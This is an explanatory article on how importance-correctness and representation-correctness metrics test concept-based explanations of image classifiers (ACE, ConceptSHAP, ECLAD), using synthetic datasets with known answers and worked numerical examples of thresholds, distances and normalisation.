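# Do importance scores in concept-based explanations favour the correct concepts? The metrics and what they show

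## What does a concept-based explanation claim, and why must its importance scores be tested?

A concept-based explanation describes how a neural network classifies its inputs. It lists patterns the network has learned to tell apart, called concepts, and gives each one an importance score for how much it matters to the predictions. Several methods produce such lists automatically, but two methods run on the same network can identify different concepts as important. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) introduced a way to test the scores, called importance correctness, along with their own explanation method. They ran the test on images they had built themselves, so they knew which features determined the label. Concepts located on those features should score high, and all other concepts low.

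One of their examples shows why people want such explanations. They took a network that sorts photographs of metal castings into sound and defective ones and extracted ten concepts from it. The top concept, with a score of 1.0, covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges. Well-formed inner edges came second with 0.49, and the background came last with 0.0. If these scores are right, they would reassure a quality engineer that the network relies on the parts of the image an inspector would check and ignores the rest. But the list alone gives no way to tell whether the scores are right.

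### Activations, gradients and concepts

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as an image, into a class score for each class it can choose from. The class with the highest score is the prediction. During training, software runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts its constants until the right class usually scores highest, without anyone writing a rule about features such as scratches.

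The network's computation runs through layers, each of which produces intermediate numbers called activations. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an image network. One of its late layers produces 512 activations at each of 49 positions, and each position corresponds to a square patch of the image. If two patches have nearly the same 512 activations, the later layers can barely distinguish them, because those activations are the only information they receive about the patches.

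The gradient of a class score, such as the score for "defective", contains one number for each activation, which is the rate at which the score changes when that activation alone increases slightly. If *a* stands for the activations of a layer and *h<sub>k</sub>(a)* for the score that the rest of the network computes from them for class *k*, the gradient is ∂*h<sub>k</sub>*/∂*a*. A positive entry means that a small increase in that activation raises the score for the class.

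A concept is a direction, an axis or a cluster in the activations that separates some inputs, or parts of inputs, from others. It doesn't have to be something a person would have a name for. People interpret a concept by looking at example images, and sometimes they can't recognise anything in particular in them.

The earliest method of this family required the user to supply the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim et al. (2018) measured, for example, how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the presence of stripes, but someone first had to think of stripes and collect pictures of them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may fail to pick the right concepts to ask about. Concept extraction removes this step by using an algorithm to search the activations of a trained network for recurring patterns,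 without any examples of what to look for.

Three extraction methods recur in the comparisons, each with its own importance score:

- ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts the images of one class into segments, clusters segments with similar activations, and gives each cluster a TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which moving the activations towards the concept raises the class score.
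- ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues, looks for a set of directions that together preserve enough information to recover the network's predictions, and scores each direction by its Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory.
- ECLAD clusters the activations belonging to single pixels and scores each cluster by relative importance, which rests on how differently the class scores respond to the concept's pixels in different classes.

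The two older components, TCAV and ACE, are still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) proposes a faster way to compute concept directions and tests it on both.

To compare a concept with anything in the image, we also need to know where the concept is. A mask marks the pixels that belong to it. ECLAD gets its masks with little extra work. It enlarges the activations of several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel has its own list of numbers, and then assigns each pixel to the nearest cluster centre. A concept's mask has a 1 at every pixel assigned to that concept and a 0 elsewhere.

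### Two claims in every entry

Each line of a concept-based explanation claims that the network has learned to tell a pattern apart from others, and that this pattern affects the predictions to the degree given by its importance score. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that all methods of this kind first extract concepts and then score them. These steps are loosely coupled; Ghorbani and colleagues remark, for example, that ACE could use any other importance score in place of TCAV.

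Their police van example shows that one claim can be true without the other. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a tidy cluster and ACE extracts it as a concept. Its importance is low, while the lettering "Police" on the side of the van scores high. Asphalt can score low because the network can distinguish it from paintwork and glass without using it to recognise vans. Posada-Moreno and colleagues likewise describe a score of zero as belonging to visual cues that the network learned but that are "functionally useless" for the prediction.

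Now suppose the asphalt had scored 0.9. The claim about learning would still be true, but anyone reading the explanation would expect the network to fail on vans parked on grass, and might spend a month collecting pictures of them. The opposite mistake is possible if a cluster mixes the lettering with scraps of bumper and sky. If the lettering drives the predictions, the cluster may deserve its high score, but the example images would give a poor idea of the pattern behind it.

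A surprising score is even harder to judge. For the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the network could well have learned to rely on them. This makes the score believable but doesn't confirm it, because the count describes the photographs rather than the network. A faulty method could also have ranked jerseys first, and the count would still have seemed to explain the result.

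### Why looking at the result is not enough

Most machine learning tasks come with recorded correct answers, such as whether a casting is defective, but there is no such record of which features a network uses. The network's parameters can be inspected, but there are millions of them, and the explanation was needed to make sense of them in the first place. The problem has persisted since 2022. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026), which extends this line of work to networks that classify time series, states again that there is no direct ground truth on what such a network relies on.

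People can check by eye whether the images grouped under a concept look alike. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked them to find the one that did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time with concepts from ACE and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that the clusters are visually coherent, but it is no evidence of their importance to the network, because people cannot tell from pictures of wheels how the network uses them.

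When people try to judge importance anyway, they tend to find what they expect, which is known as confirmation bias. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people confidently drew opposite conclusions from identical explanations, although those explanations assigned importance to individual features, such as pixels, instead of concepts. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe how the bias might arise in a factory. A network wrongly rejects a casting that has dark edges and, elsewhere, a shiny patch. The engineer knows that edges matter and blames them, when the patch caused the error. The same bias could have affected their own casting example. They compared the concepts with expert knowledge by visual inspection and found that they agreed, which is encouraging, but a reader primed to look for defects would also see agreement.

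An experiment by Kim et al., described in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), shows how wrong such judgements can be. The images showed an object, such as a cab, with a caption underneath. Some networks had learned to classify by the object and others by the caption, and the experimenters identified which by testing each network on the object alone and on the caption alone. They then asked 50 people to work it out from saliency maps, which give an importance to every pixel. Only 52% got it right, about what guessing would give. With TCAV scores, people almost always got it right. This is evidence in favour of TCAV, but the case was easy because there were only two candidate concepts, both chosen by the experimenters, and one clearly dominated. The set-up is more useful than the result for deciding how to test scores, because the experimenters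 could tell how many people were right only by having an approximate answer from a source other than the explanations.

Importance scores can also be tested without people, by altering the images. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Keeping only the five most important concepts preserved roughly 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. This is better evidence than people's impressions, but it tests the top five as a group, so it would not reveal that the third concept deserved a score near zero. A photograph with missing pieces may also resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the holes themselves could cause some of the errors. Ghorbani and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the result with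 removal in random order.

### Building images with a known answer

Researchers can get around not knowing the correct concepts by creating the data themselves. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) states that there are no established quantitative evaluations of concepts, partly because quite different sets of concepts can represent the same data equally well, so it uses synthetic images for its measurements.

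Yeh and colleagues had done something similar in 2019. Their images could contain any of 15 shapes, each present with probability one half, and only five of the shapes affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the image patches closest to each extracted concept and named the shape the patches had in common. ConceptSHAP recovered all five relevant shapes and ACE recovered three. The study tested the claim about learning, though people still did the matching, and it did not check whether the importance scores were right.

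Posada-Moreno and colleagues added exact locations. They argue that a label recording only whether an image contains a certain shape is a weak check, because a concept can correlate with the label across a whole dataset and still respond to a different part of the picture. So they built every image from primitives, features whose position they stored as a mask when they drew them. Extracted concepts also have masks, so a program can compare the two without anyone inspecting the images. A concept counts as aligned if its masks lie close enough to a primitive that decides the label, and as unaligned otherwise.

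The simplest of their six synthetic datasets is AB. It has two classes of 200 images, each 224 by 224 pixels, and four primitives:

| Primitive | Appearance | Where it occurs | Score in a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | cork texture | class A only | high |
| Letter B | plain green | class B only | high |
| Plus sign | cotton texture | every image | near zero |
| Background | orange-peel texture | every image | near zero |

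The plus sign is included to test whether a method wrongly gives it a high importance score. It has a clear outline and its own texture, so a network may well learn to tell it apart, and an extraction method can correctly report it as a concept.

This table can be treated as an answer key because, by construction, only the letters differ between the A and B images. The plus sign and the background appear in both classes, so a network that used nothing else would be right about half the time. A network that labels nearly every image correctly must therefore be using the letters. The letters differ in both shape and filling, which makes the test simpler because the same mask covers the evidence whether the network uses the outline of the B or its green colour.

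This test of the importance scores requires a network that has learned the task, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained each one until it stopped improving. They also repeated the procedure with five network designs and 20 random starting points, because results from a single network might reflect a quirk of that network.

They state openly that the test still depends on an assumption, because the answer key describes the data, an explanation is supposed to describe the network, and high accuracy only partly connects the two. Holzapfel and colleagues (2026) also assume that a network trained on such data relies on the primitives that distinguish the classes. By elimination, an accurate network must use at least one of the letters on AB, but it need not use both. A network that detected only the B, and answered "A" whenever it found none, would also make no errors. Posada-Moreno and colleagues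 therefore assume only that a network learns some subset of the deciding features, and on AB they require high scores for some of the letter concepts, not all of them.

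## Which extracted concepts count as correct?

Before comparing importance scores, Posada-Moreno and colleagues sort the extracted concepts into aligned and unaligned ones. A program computes a mask for every concept in every image, measures the distance between these masks and those of each primitive, and assigns the concept to its nearest primitive. The concept counts as aligned if that primitive decides the label and the distance is below a threshold. All other concepts count as unaligned, including one that picks out the plus sign in AB perfectly, because the plus sign does not decide the label.

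Since this sorting settles which scores ought to be high, a mistake in it can make a good scoring method look bad.

### Masks for methods that do not produce them

Only ECLAD produces masks on its own, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues had to add a way to locate concepts for the other two methods.

For ACE, each image was cut into patches with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Each patch was resized and run through the network by itself, and its activations were compared with the concept's direction. The matching patches together form the mask, so its outline follows colour boundaries, whether or not the network uses them. This works well for a plain green B, but less well for a cork-textured A that is harder to separate from its background.

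ConceptSHAP describes each concept as an axis, and every position in the chosen layer has a value on that axis. Posada-Moreno and colleagues enlarged this grid of values to the size of the image and kept everything above the mean as the mask, a cut-off that worked well compared with the fixed ones they tried. Both steps make the masks crude. Each of VGG-16's 49 positions covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a mask can't closely follow the outline of a letter. And if the values are spread evenly around their mean, the mask covers about half the image, whatever the concept. A ConceptSHAP concept could therefore look badly placed even if its axis were good.

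ECLAD's own masks have a different weakness. An activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the network's response to a letter spreads to the pixels around it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues call this a halo. They examined it with a DenseNet-121, one of their five network designs, trained on a version of AB with more irrelevant symbols. When they clustered the activations of a single late layer, the concepts had large halos and some of the symbols disappeared. A single early layer produced concepts for edges and colours instead of letters. Combining four layers from different depths reduced the halos and recovered the symbols, so the position of a concept's mask depends on the extraction settings as well as the network.

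### The distance between a concept and a primitive

Posada-Moreno and colleagues wanted a distance that stays small when a concept surrounds a letter without touching it, because the concept may still be the network's response to that letter.

They start from the primitive's mask and look up, for each of its pixels, the distance to the nearest pixel of the concept. The sum of these distances is the one-way distance from the primitive *p* to the concept *c*, written dst(*p*, *c*). They then do the same in the other direction, add the two results and average over all images in the dataset:

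DST(*p*, *c*) = average over all images of [ dst(*p*, *c*) + dst(*c*, *p*) ]

The program finds the nearest pixels with the Euclidean distance transform, which replaces every 1 in a mask with the straight-line distance to the nearest 0. It first swaps the 0s and 1s in the concept's mask, so the transform gives every pixel outside the concept its distance to the concept. It then multiplies the result by the primitive's mask to keep only the values on the primitive, and adds these up.

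To see how this behaves, suppose a letter occupies pixels 3 to 5 of a strip. The table compares four possible concepts with the letter and also gives their Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap that divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one.

| Concept's pixels | Letter to concept | Concept to letter | Distance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
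| 1, 2, 6 and 7 (a halo) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 + 2 + 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 to 22 | 17 + 16 + 15 | 15 + 16 + 17 | 96 | 0 |

The Jaccard index is 0 for the halo, for the concept right beside the letter and for the one at the far end of the strip, while the distance separates them clearly. Posada-Moreno and colleagues raise this objection to existing overlap measures, which they say perform poorly when a concept covers the surroundings of a primitive. They also name the adjusted Rand score, which measures how far two masks agree on which pairs of pixels belong together, corrected for chance agreement. Like the Jaccard index, it depends only on how many pixels lie in both masks, in one of them or in neither, so moving a concept further from the letter changes neither score once the two no longer overlap.

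The distance has to be measured in both directions. If a concept covers the entire strip, the distance from letter to concept is zero, because every pixel of the letter lies inside the concept. Only the distance from concept to letter shows that the concept covers far too much.

The definition gives no distance when a mask contains no pixels, as happens for the letter A in every image of class B. Anyone implementing the formula has to choose a value for these images, which make up half of the AB dataset.

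### Large masks have large distances

The distance is a sum, so it grows with the size of the masks. Stacking ten copies of the strip makes a small image with the letter on pixels 3 to 5 of each row and the concept on pixels 4 to 6. The concept is still one pixel off and the Jaccard index is still 0.5, but the distance rises from 2 to 20.

This matters in Big-Small, another of the six synthetic datasets. Its images contain a blue letter B that is 100 pixels high in one class and 40 in the other, and the classes differ only in this size. Enlarging a picture by a factor of 2.5 multiplies the number of pixels by 6.25 and every distance by 2.5, so the same relative misfit produces a distance about 16 times as large for the big B as for the small one. A single threshold could accept the concept on the small B and reject an equally good concept on the big one.

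Size also affects which primitive is nearest. Suppose the strip is 30 pixels long, with background everywhere except on the letter. The concept on pixels 20 to 22 lies entirely on the background, but the program would assign it to the letter, because the distance also includes the path from every background pixel to the concept. These paths add up to 178, while the distance to the letter is only 96.

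The threshold is meant to catch such cases. Posada-Moreno and colleagues explain that it reduces the number of aligned concepts that have no semantic meaning. In this example, any threshold below 96 would work.

### Where to put the threshold

*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) adapts ECLAD to time series such as sensor readings and sets the threshold at 20% of the maximum possible distance. Its masks mark time steps instead of pixels, so the strip shows what the paper measures reasonably accurately.

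Two three-pixel masks at opposite ends of a 30-pixel strip are 156 apart, so a 20% limit is about 31. The concept on pixels 6 to 8, beside the letter, has a distance of 12 and would count as aligned. The one on pixels 20 to 22 would not. If the limit were 5%, or 7.8, the concept beside the letter would also count as unaligned, although neither the network nor the explanation had changed.

Importance correctness is the average importance of the aligned concepts minus that of the unaligned ones, so it can change with the threshold for alignment. Suppose the concept on pixels 4 to 6 has an importance of 1.0, the one on 6 to 8 has 0.9, and the one on 20 to 22 has 0.1. With the threshold at 20%, the first two are aligned and average 0.95, so importance correctness is 0.85. With the threshold at 5%, only the first is aligned and the other two average 0.5, so importance correctness falls to 0.5.

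The right threshold depends on what the middle concept is. If it is part of a halo, the network is responding to the letter, and the stricter threshold wrongly counts the concept's score as an error. If it responds to something else that happens to be next to the letter, the looser threshold counts a mistake as correct. The masks alone don't show which is the case, and the importance score can't be used to decide because it is what the test is meant to check.

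### Representation correctness

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also use the distance to judge how precisely a method locates the deciding features. Representation correctness is the average distance between the aligned concepts and their nearest primitives, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

RC = −(1/*n*) × (DST<sub>1</sub> + DST<sub>2</sub> + … + DST<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of aligned concepts, and each DST is the distance from one aligned concept to its nearest primitive. The best possible value is zero. The calculation does not use importance scores.

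Posada-Moreno and colleagues found that ECLAD's representation correctness was comparable to ACE's and consistently better than ConceptSHAP's. ACE did better where the deciding feature had a clear boundary, such as the green B or defects in photographs of leather. ECLAD did better on less distinct features, such as the cork-textured A. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute ConceptSHAP's poor results to information lost when it compresses the activations onto a few axes. That may be true, but the coarse grid and the cut at the mean would also worsen its results, and representation correctness can't separate the effect of a badly chosen axis from that of a badly drawn mask.

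The threshold also limits how bad the result can be, because every aligned concept is closer than the threshold and so their average is too. Lowering the threshold removes the worst-placed concepts from the average, which improves representation correctness without improving the explanation. When no concept is aligned, there is nothing to average, so Holzapfel and colleagues assign a fixed value of 40% of the maximum penalty to be able to plot the result. If the threshold is a percentage of the same maximum, this value is twice as bad as the worst result an explanation with aligned concepts can get. The convention is reasonable, but it means that an average over many networks partly reflects how often a method found no aligned concepts.

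Representation correctness does not penalise a method for missing a deciding feature as long as the method finds another one. A method that located the B perfectly and missed the A would score zero, the best possible score. In one ResNet-34 trained on AB, ECLAD extracted separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign. From the same network, ACE extracted the B and the plus sign but not the A, and ConceptSHAP extracted two concepts related to the B but none related to the A or the plus sign.

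Whether this is too generous depends on what an explanation should include. A network can solve AB using only the B, and Holzapfel and colleagues put the general minimum at N − 1 primitives for N classes when each class has its own primitive. An explanation that contains only the B could therefore describe everything the network needs. But ECLAD's result suggests that this network had also learned to distinguish the A, and an explanation is supposed to list what the network has learned.

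### Other measures can give other winners

The way we compare an explanation with recorded locations can change which explanation method looks best. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied this with saliency maps instead of extracted concepts. They applied four saliency methods to networks trained on synthetic shapes in two and three dimensions, brain scans and chest scans. They recorded the location of each target in four ways, as a filled region, an outline, a box or a point. Their rankings combined four measures of agreement: overlap, whether the peak of the map falls on the target, how much of the importance lies inside the target, and distance. They calculated each measure twice, once from the full range of values in the map (soft) and once from a mask of its strongest pixels (hard).

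On the two-dimensional shapes, with soft measures, Integrated Gradients agreed best with filled regions and Guided Grad-CAM agreed best with outlines, even though each method's maps were the same in both comparisons.

Switching from soft to hard measures made even more difference on the brain scans. Measured against filled regions, Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM swapped places. With soft measures, Guided Grad-CAM had an average standardised score of 1.23 and Grad-CAM had 0.14. With hard measures, based on the strongest 10% of each map, Guided Grad-CAM had 0.29 and Grad-CAM had 1.21.

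For each method, Karagoz and colleagues also ranked the four types of ground truth by how well the method agreed with them, and checked whether the soft and hard measures gave the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes but −0.17 for the chest scans, where the best-fitting type of ground truth differed between the two measures for three of the four methods. The simplest synthetic data gave the most stable results, which is somewhat reassuring for a test that relies on images like AB, but also means that stable results on AB are a poor guide to results on photographs.

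These experiments did not include ECLAD or its distance. Their distance measure was the Hausdorff distance, which in its hard form takes the largest mismatch between two masks, whereas ECLAD sums all the mismatches. Still, the Hausdorff distance was the measure most sensitive to the choice of threshold, and the procedure for concepts involves several similar choices: the cut that turns ConceptSHAP's values into a mask, the distance itself and the limit for alignment. Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a result is when the threshold changes. They also warn that a high alignment score does not show that an explanation is faithful to the network.

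### Accurate concept classifiers can still respond to the wrong thing

Checking locations is stricter than the usual way of judging a concept direction. To find a direction for "car", researchers typically train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of pictures with cars from those of pictures without. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, they assume its direction represents cars. ACE also depends on such directions for its importance scores and, in this comparison, for its masks.

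Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption on 148 types of object, using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They first trained an ordinary probe for each object with 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that did not. They then trained a second probe, replacing the pictures of the object with false positives, which are pictures the first probe had wrongly judged to contain it. The second probe for "car" therefore never saw a picture labelled as containing a car. On new pictures, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the probes trained on false positives 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

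So cues that merely accompany an object are nearly enough to detect it. For cars, these included roads and vegetation. For buildings, the probes often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because they indicate an outdoor scene.

The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from accompanying cues. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the first probe selected the second probe's training pictures, which was bound to make the two somewhat similar.

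Checking locations would expose many of these cases. If a direction for "car" responds to roads, its mask lies on the road, at a large distance from the car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used locations to obtain better directions. When they trained probes to match object masks, the car probe responded more to shiny metal and less to the surrounding scene.

Location cannot distinguish relevant from irrelevant concepts when two cues occupy the same pixels, as in the synthetic dataset colorGB. Every image contains an A or a B, chosen at random, and the label depends only on whether the letter is blue or green. A network might have one concept for the shape of the A and another for the colour blue. Both would lie on the letter, so both would count as aligned and should supposedly have high importance, even though the shape does not affect the label.

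The opposite happens in the dataset CO, where the network must distinguish a C from an O. Both letters have the same texture, and the O differs only in being closed on the right. A concept confined to that closing stroke would capture exactly the difference between the classes. But the primitive is the whole O, so every pixel on the O's left side would add to this concept's distance from it. A concept covering the entire letter would be closer, and with a strict enough threshold the more precise concept would count as unaligned.

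## How does importance correctness turn the scores into one number, and what does normalisation change?

Importance correctness (IC) is more than the difference between the average importance of the aligned concepts and that of the unaligned ones. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also divide this difference by the largest importance of any concept:

IC = (1/*M*) × [ (1/*n*<sub>a</sub>) × Σ<sub>aligned</sub> |*I*| − (1/*n*<sub>u</sub>) × Σ<sub>unaligned</sub> |*I*| ]

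Here *I* is a concept's importance score and |*I*| is its absolute value, the score without any minus sign. The group sizes are *n*<sub>a</sub> and *n*<sub>u</sub>, and *M* is the largest |*I*| in either group.

Suppose an explanation of a network trained on AB contains five concepts. Two lie on the letters and have scores of 1.0 and 0.4. The other three lie on the plus sign and the background and have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The aligned average is 0.7, the unaligned average is 0.1, and the largest score is 1.0, so IC is (0.7 − 0.1)/1.0 = 0.6. This means that the average score of the letter concepts is higher than that of the irrelevant concepts by 60% of the largest score.

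A perfect explanation would score 1.0, so this one falls short by 0.4. The three irrelevant concepts account for only 0.1 of that, and the second letter's low score accounts for the other 0.3. That low score may be correct if the network relies mostly on the other letter.

### The range and the level of chance

IC is 1 only if every aligned concept has the top score and every unaligned concept has a score of zero. It is −1 in the opposite case and 0 if all concepts have the same score.

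Scores unrelated to alignment also give an IC of zero on average. Suppose we assign the five scores at random, two to the letter concepts and three to the others. Each concept's expected score is then 0.34, the mean of the five, so the expected difference between the groups is zero. The largest score is the same in every assignment, so normalising by it keeps the average at zero. The ten possible assignments give IC values from −0.48 to 0.6, which add up to exactly zero.

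A single IC value can still be high by luck. Three of the ten deals give an IC of 0.35 or more, and one gives the full 0.6. With such a short list of concepts, an IC of 0.6 from one network is weak evidence that a method scores concepts correctly. Averaging over the 20 random starting points that Posada-Moreno and colleagues used reduces the effect of luck. If the cards were dealt again for each of 20 networks, the average IC would usually lie within about 0.16 of zero.

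Besides zero, another baseline worth beating is a method that gives 1.0 to any distinct object and 0 to the background without using the predictions. If it lists the two letters, the plus sign and two pieces of background, its aligned average is 1.0 and its unaligned average is 0.33. Its IC is therefore 0.67, higher than in the first example, even though it gives full importance to the plus sign, which the dataset includes to catch this mistake. The version of AB with four irrelevant symbols is a harder test, because the same method would give wrong scores to four of the six unaligned concepts and its IC would drop to 0.33.

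### Dividing by the largest score

The division makes scores from methods with different scales comparable. Shapley values, for example, split a total among the concepts, so they tend to get smaller as the number of concepts grows. If we multiply all five scores in the first example by ten, the difference between the averages grows from 0.6 to 6, but the largest score also grows from 1 to 10, so IC stays at 0.6.

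Adding a constant does change the result. With 0.5 added to every score, the aligned concepts have 1.5 and 0.9, and the unaligned ones have 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.6 apart, but the largest score is now 1.5, so IC falls to 0.4. The drop makes sense as long as a score of zero means "no influence", because under the new scores even the background has some influence.

The effect of normalisation is harder to defend when one correct score grows. If the top letter's score rises from 1.0 to 4.0 and the other scores stay the same, the aligned average rises to 2.2 and the difference to 2.1, but the divisor is now 4.0, so IC falls from 0.6 to 0.525. The explanation gets a worse mark even though an aligned concept gained importance and no irrelevant concept did, because the other letter's 0.4 is now only a tenth of the top score. However large the top score becomes, IC stays just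 above 0.5, because one dominant concept out of two aligned ones contributes half of the maximum. With five aligned concepts, it would contribute a fifth.

An extreme score on one irrelevant concept lowers IC less than one might expect. Suppose that two of ten concepts are aligned, and that one background concept has a huge score while all the others are close to zero. The unaligned average is then about an eighth of the top score, and IC is about −0.13. A reader would wrongly believe that the network relies almost entirely on the background, yet the explanation's IC is close to the value for random scores.

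The division also removes information about the overall size of the scores. A method that gives one letter a score of 0.001 and everything else zero gets the same IC as a method that gives the letter 1.0 instead. If all the scores are exactly zero, IC is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Such cases can arise in practice. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that their time series tasks are so simple that a network needs only one meaningful concept. ConceptSHAP measures importance by how much accuracy drops without a concept, and if several concepts carry the same information, removing any one of them can leave accuracy perfect. All the scores may then be tiny, and whichever happens to be largest sets the scale. *CENDRe* adds a small constant to the divisor when scaling its own importance scores, which avoids division by zero but would not make tiny scores more informative.

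The division does not change ECLAD's relative importance scores. They are already divided by the largest value found for any concept, so the top score always has size 1 and *M* is always 1. This holds even if the network barely responds to any of the extracted concepts, so relative importance cannot show that none of them matters much.

Dividing separately for each network also matters. Suppose a method gives one network the scores in the first example and another network scores ten times as large. Calculated separately, IC is 0.6 for both. Pooling all ten concepts into one formula would make the largest score 10 and the averages 3.85 and 0.55, so IC would be only 0.33. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe representation correctness as an average over the aligned concepts from all networks, so an implementer might pool the concepts for IC too. This would penalise ConceptSHAP if its scores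 varied in scale between networks, but not relative importance, which has the same maximum for every network.

### Why TCAV scores need a different zero

If a concept is irrelevant to a class, moving towards it should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, which gives a TCAV score of about 0.5. A score of zero instead means that moving towards the concept lowers the class score in every image.

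IC needs zero to mean "unimportant", so Posada-Moreno and colleagues first convert ACE's scores:

*I* = 2 × TCAV − 1

This turns 0.5 into 0, 1 into 1 and 0 into −1. Without the conversion, every useless concept would enter the formula with a score of about 0.5. The following example shows how much this would cost ACE:

| Concept | Raw TCAV score | Recentred score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
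| Aligned 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unaligned 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Unaligned 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **IC** | **0.40** | **0.80** |

The raw averages are 0.95 and 0.55, and the recentred ones are 0.9 and 0.1. The largest score in both columns is 1.0. Recentring doubles ACE's IC here, although both columns contain the same information. Comparing ACE with ECLAD on raw TCAV scores would therefore have been unfair to ACE.

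Recentring can exaggerate small differences when all TCAV scores are close to 0.5. In a class of 200 images, suppose moving towards a letter raises the class score in 104 images, and moving towards the background does so in 100. The TCAV scores are 0.52 and 0.50, which most people would call no difference. The recentred scores are 0.04 and 0. Dividing by the largest turns them into 1 and 0, so IC is a perfect 1.0. On the raw scores, IC would have been 0.04, which reflects far better how little the method found.

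ACE has a safeguard against reading too much into small differences. Posada-Moreno and colleagues calculated TCAV 50 times for each concept, and the procedure they describe includes a statistical test of whether a concept's scores differ from those for random images. But the IC formula doesn't include the result of that test, so the test only helps if someone removes the concepts that fail it before calculating IC.

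### Positive and negative scores

Recentred TCAV scores can be negative, and so can relative importance. A network that distinguishes sound from defective castings might use a well-formed edge as evidence against a defect. The edge then matters as much as a scratch does, but its score could have the opposite sign. If one aligned concept has a score of 0.9 and another −0.9, their average is zero, as if neither mattered, while the average of their absolute values is 0.9.

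Absolute values also prevent errors from cancelling out. If an explanation gives two background concepts scores of 0.4 and −0.4, both scores are wrong, but without absolute values they would average to zero.

The ECLAD-ts paper leaves some doubt about whether IC uses absolute values. Holzapfel and colleagues describe IC as the mean importance of the aligned concepts minus that of the unaligned ones, divided by the maximum, and do not mention absolute values. Their scores run from −1 to 1. A concept scores near 1 if it helps the network tell the classes apart, and near −1 if it brings the class scores closer together and makes the network less sure of its answer. They say they apply the metric from the original ECLAD paper, so they probably used absolute values, but following their description literally could give very different results.

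Suppose the only aligned concept has a score of 1.0 and the only unaligned one has −0.5. With absolute values, IC is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With signed values, it is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, which is outside the range from −1 to 1. Signed values would raise IC when an explanation wrongly gives the background a negative score. According to the answer key, the background should not influence the prediction in either direction, so absolute values are the better choice.

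Because it uses absolute values, IC measures whether a method scores the right concepts as influential, but not whether it gets the direction of their influence right. Suppose ACE extracts the letter B from the images of class B and gives it a TCAV score of 0, meaning that moving towards the letter B always makes the network less likely to answer "B". An accurate network should do the reverse. Yet the recentred score is −1 and its absolute value is 1, so the concept counts as perfectly scored.

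In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel and colleagues combine each concept's signed class scores into one number before they calculate any correctness metric. Each concept starts with one score per class, scaled so that the largest absolute score in the whole explanation is 1. They take the score with the largest absolute value, subtract the average score for the other classes, and halve the absolute value of the result. With two classes, a concept with scores of 0.8 and −0.8 gets 0.8 because it favours one class over the other, while a concept with 0.8 for both gets 0 because it favours neither.

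This changes the scale again. A concept that scores 1.0 for one class and 0 for the other gets a combined score of 0.5. If that is the highest combined score, anyone using these scores in the IC formula would need to divide them by 0.5 to make the maximum 1 again.

### One list for all classes

ECLAD and ConceptSHAP produce one list of concepts for all classes, while ACE produces a separate list for each class. Posada-Moreno and colleagues combine ACE's lists before calculating the metrics.

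The combined list can have a lower IC than either of its parts. Suppose ACE finds one aligned and one unaligned concept in each class, with the following recentred scores:

| List | Aligned | Unaligned | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Class B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.55 |

On its own, class B does well because its best score of 0.4 is the maximum. In the combined list, that score is compared with the 1.0 from class A. This is reasonable for judging an explanation of the whole network, since a reader who sees both lists would conclude that the letter A matters more than the letter B. But it means that ACE's scores must be correct across classes, not only within each class, to achieve a high IC.

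Combining the lists also avoids some undefined scores. If ACE finds no concept for the letter A, as happened in the ResNet-34 described earlier, the list for class A may contain no aligned concepts, which leaves the formula with nothing to average. The combined list still has a score if class B has at least one aligned concept.

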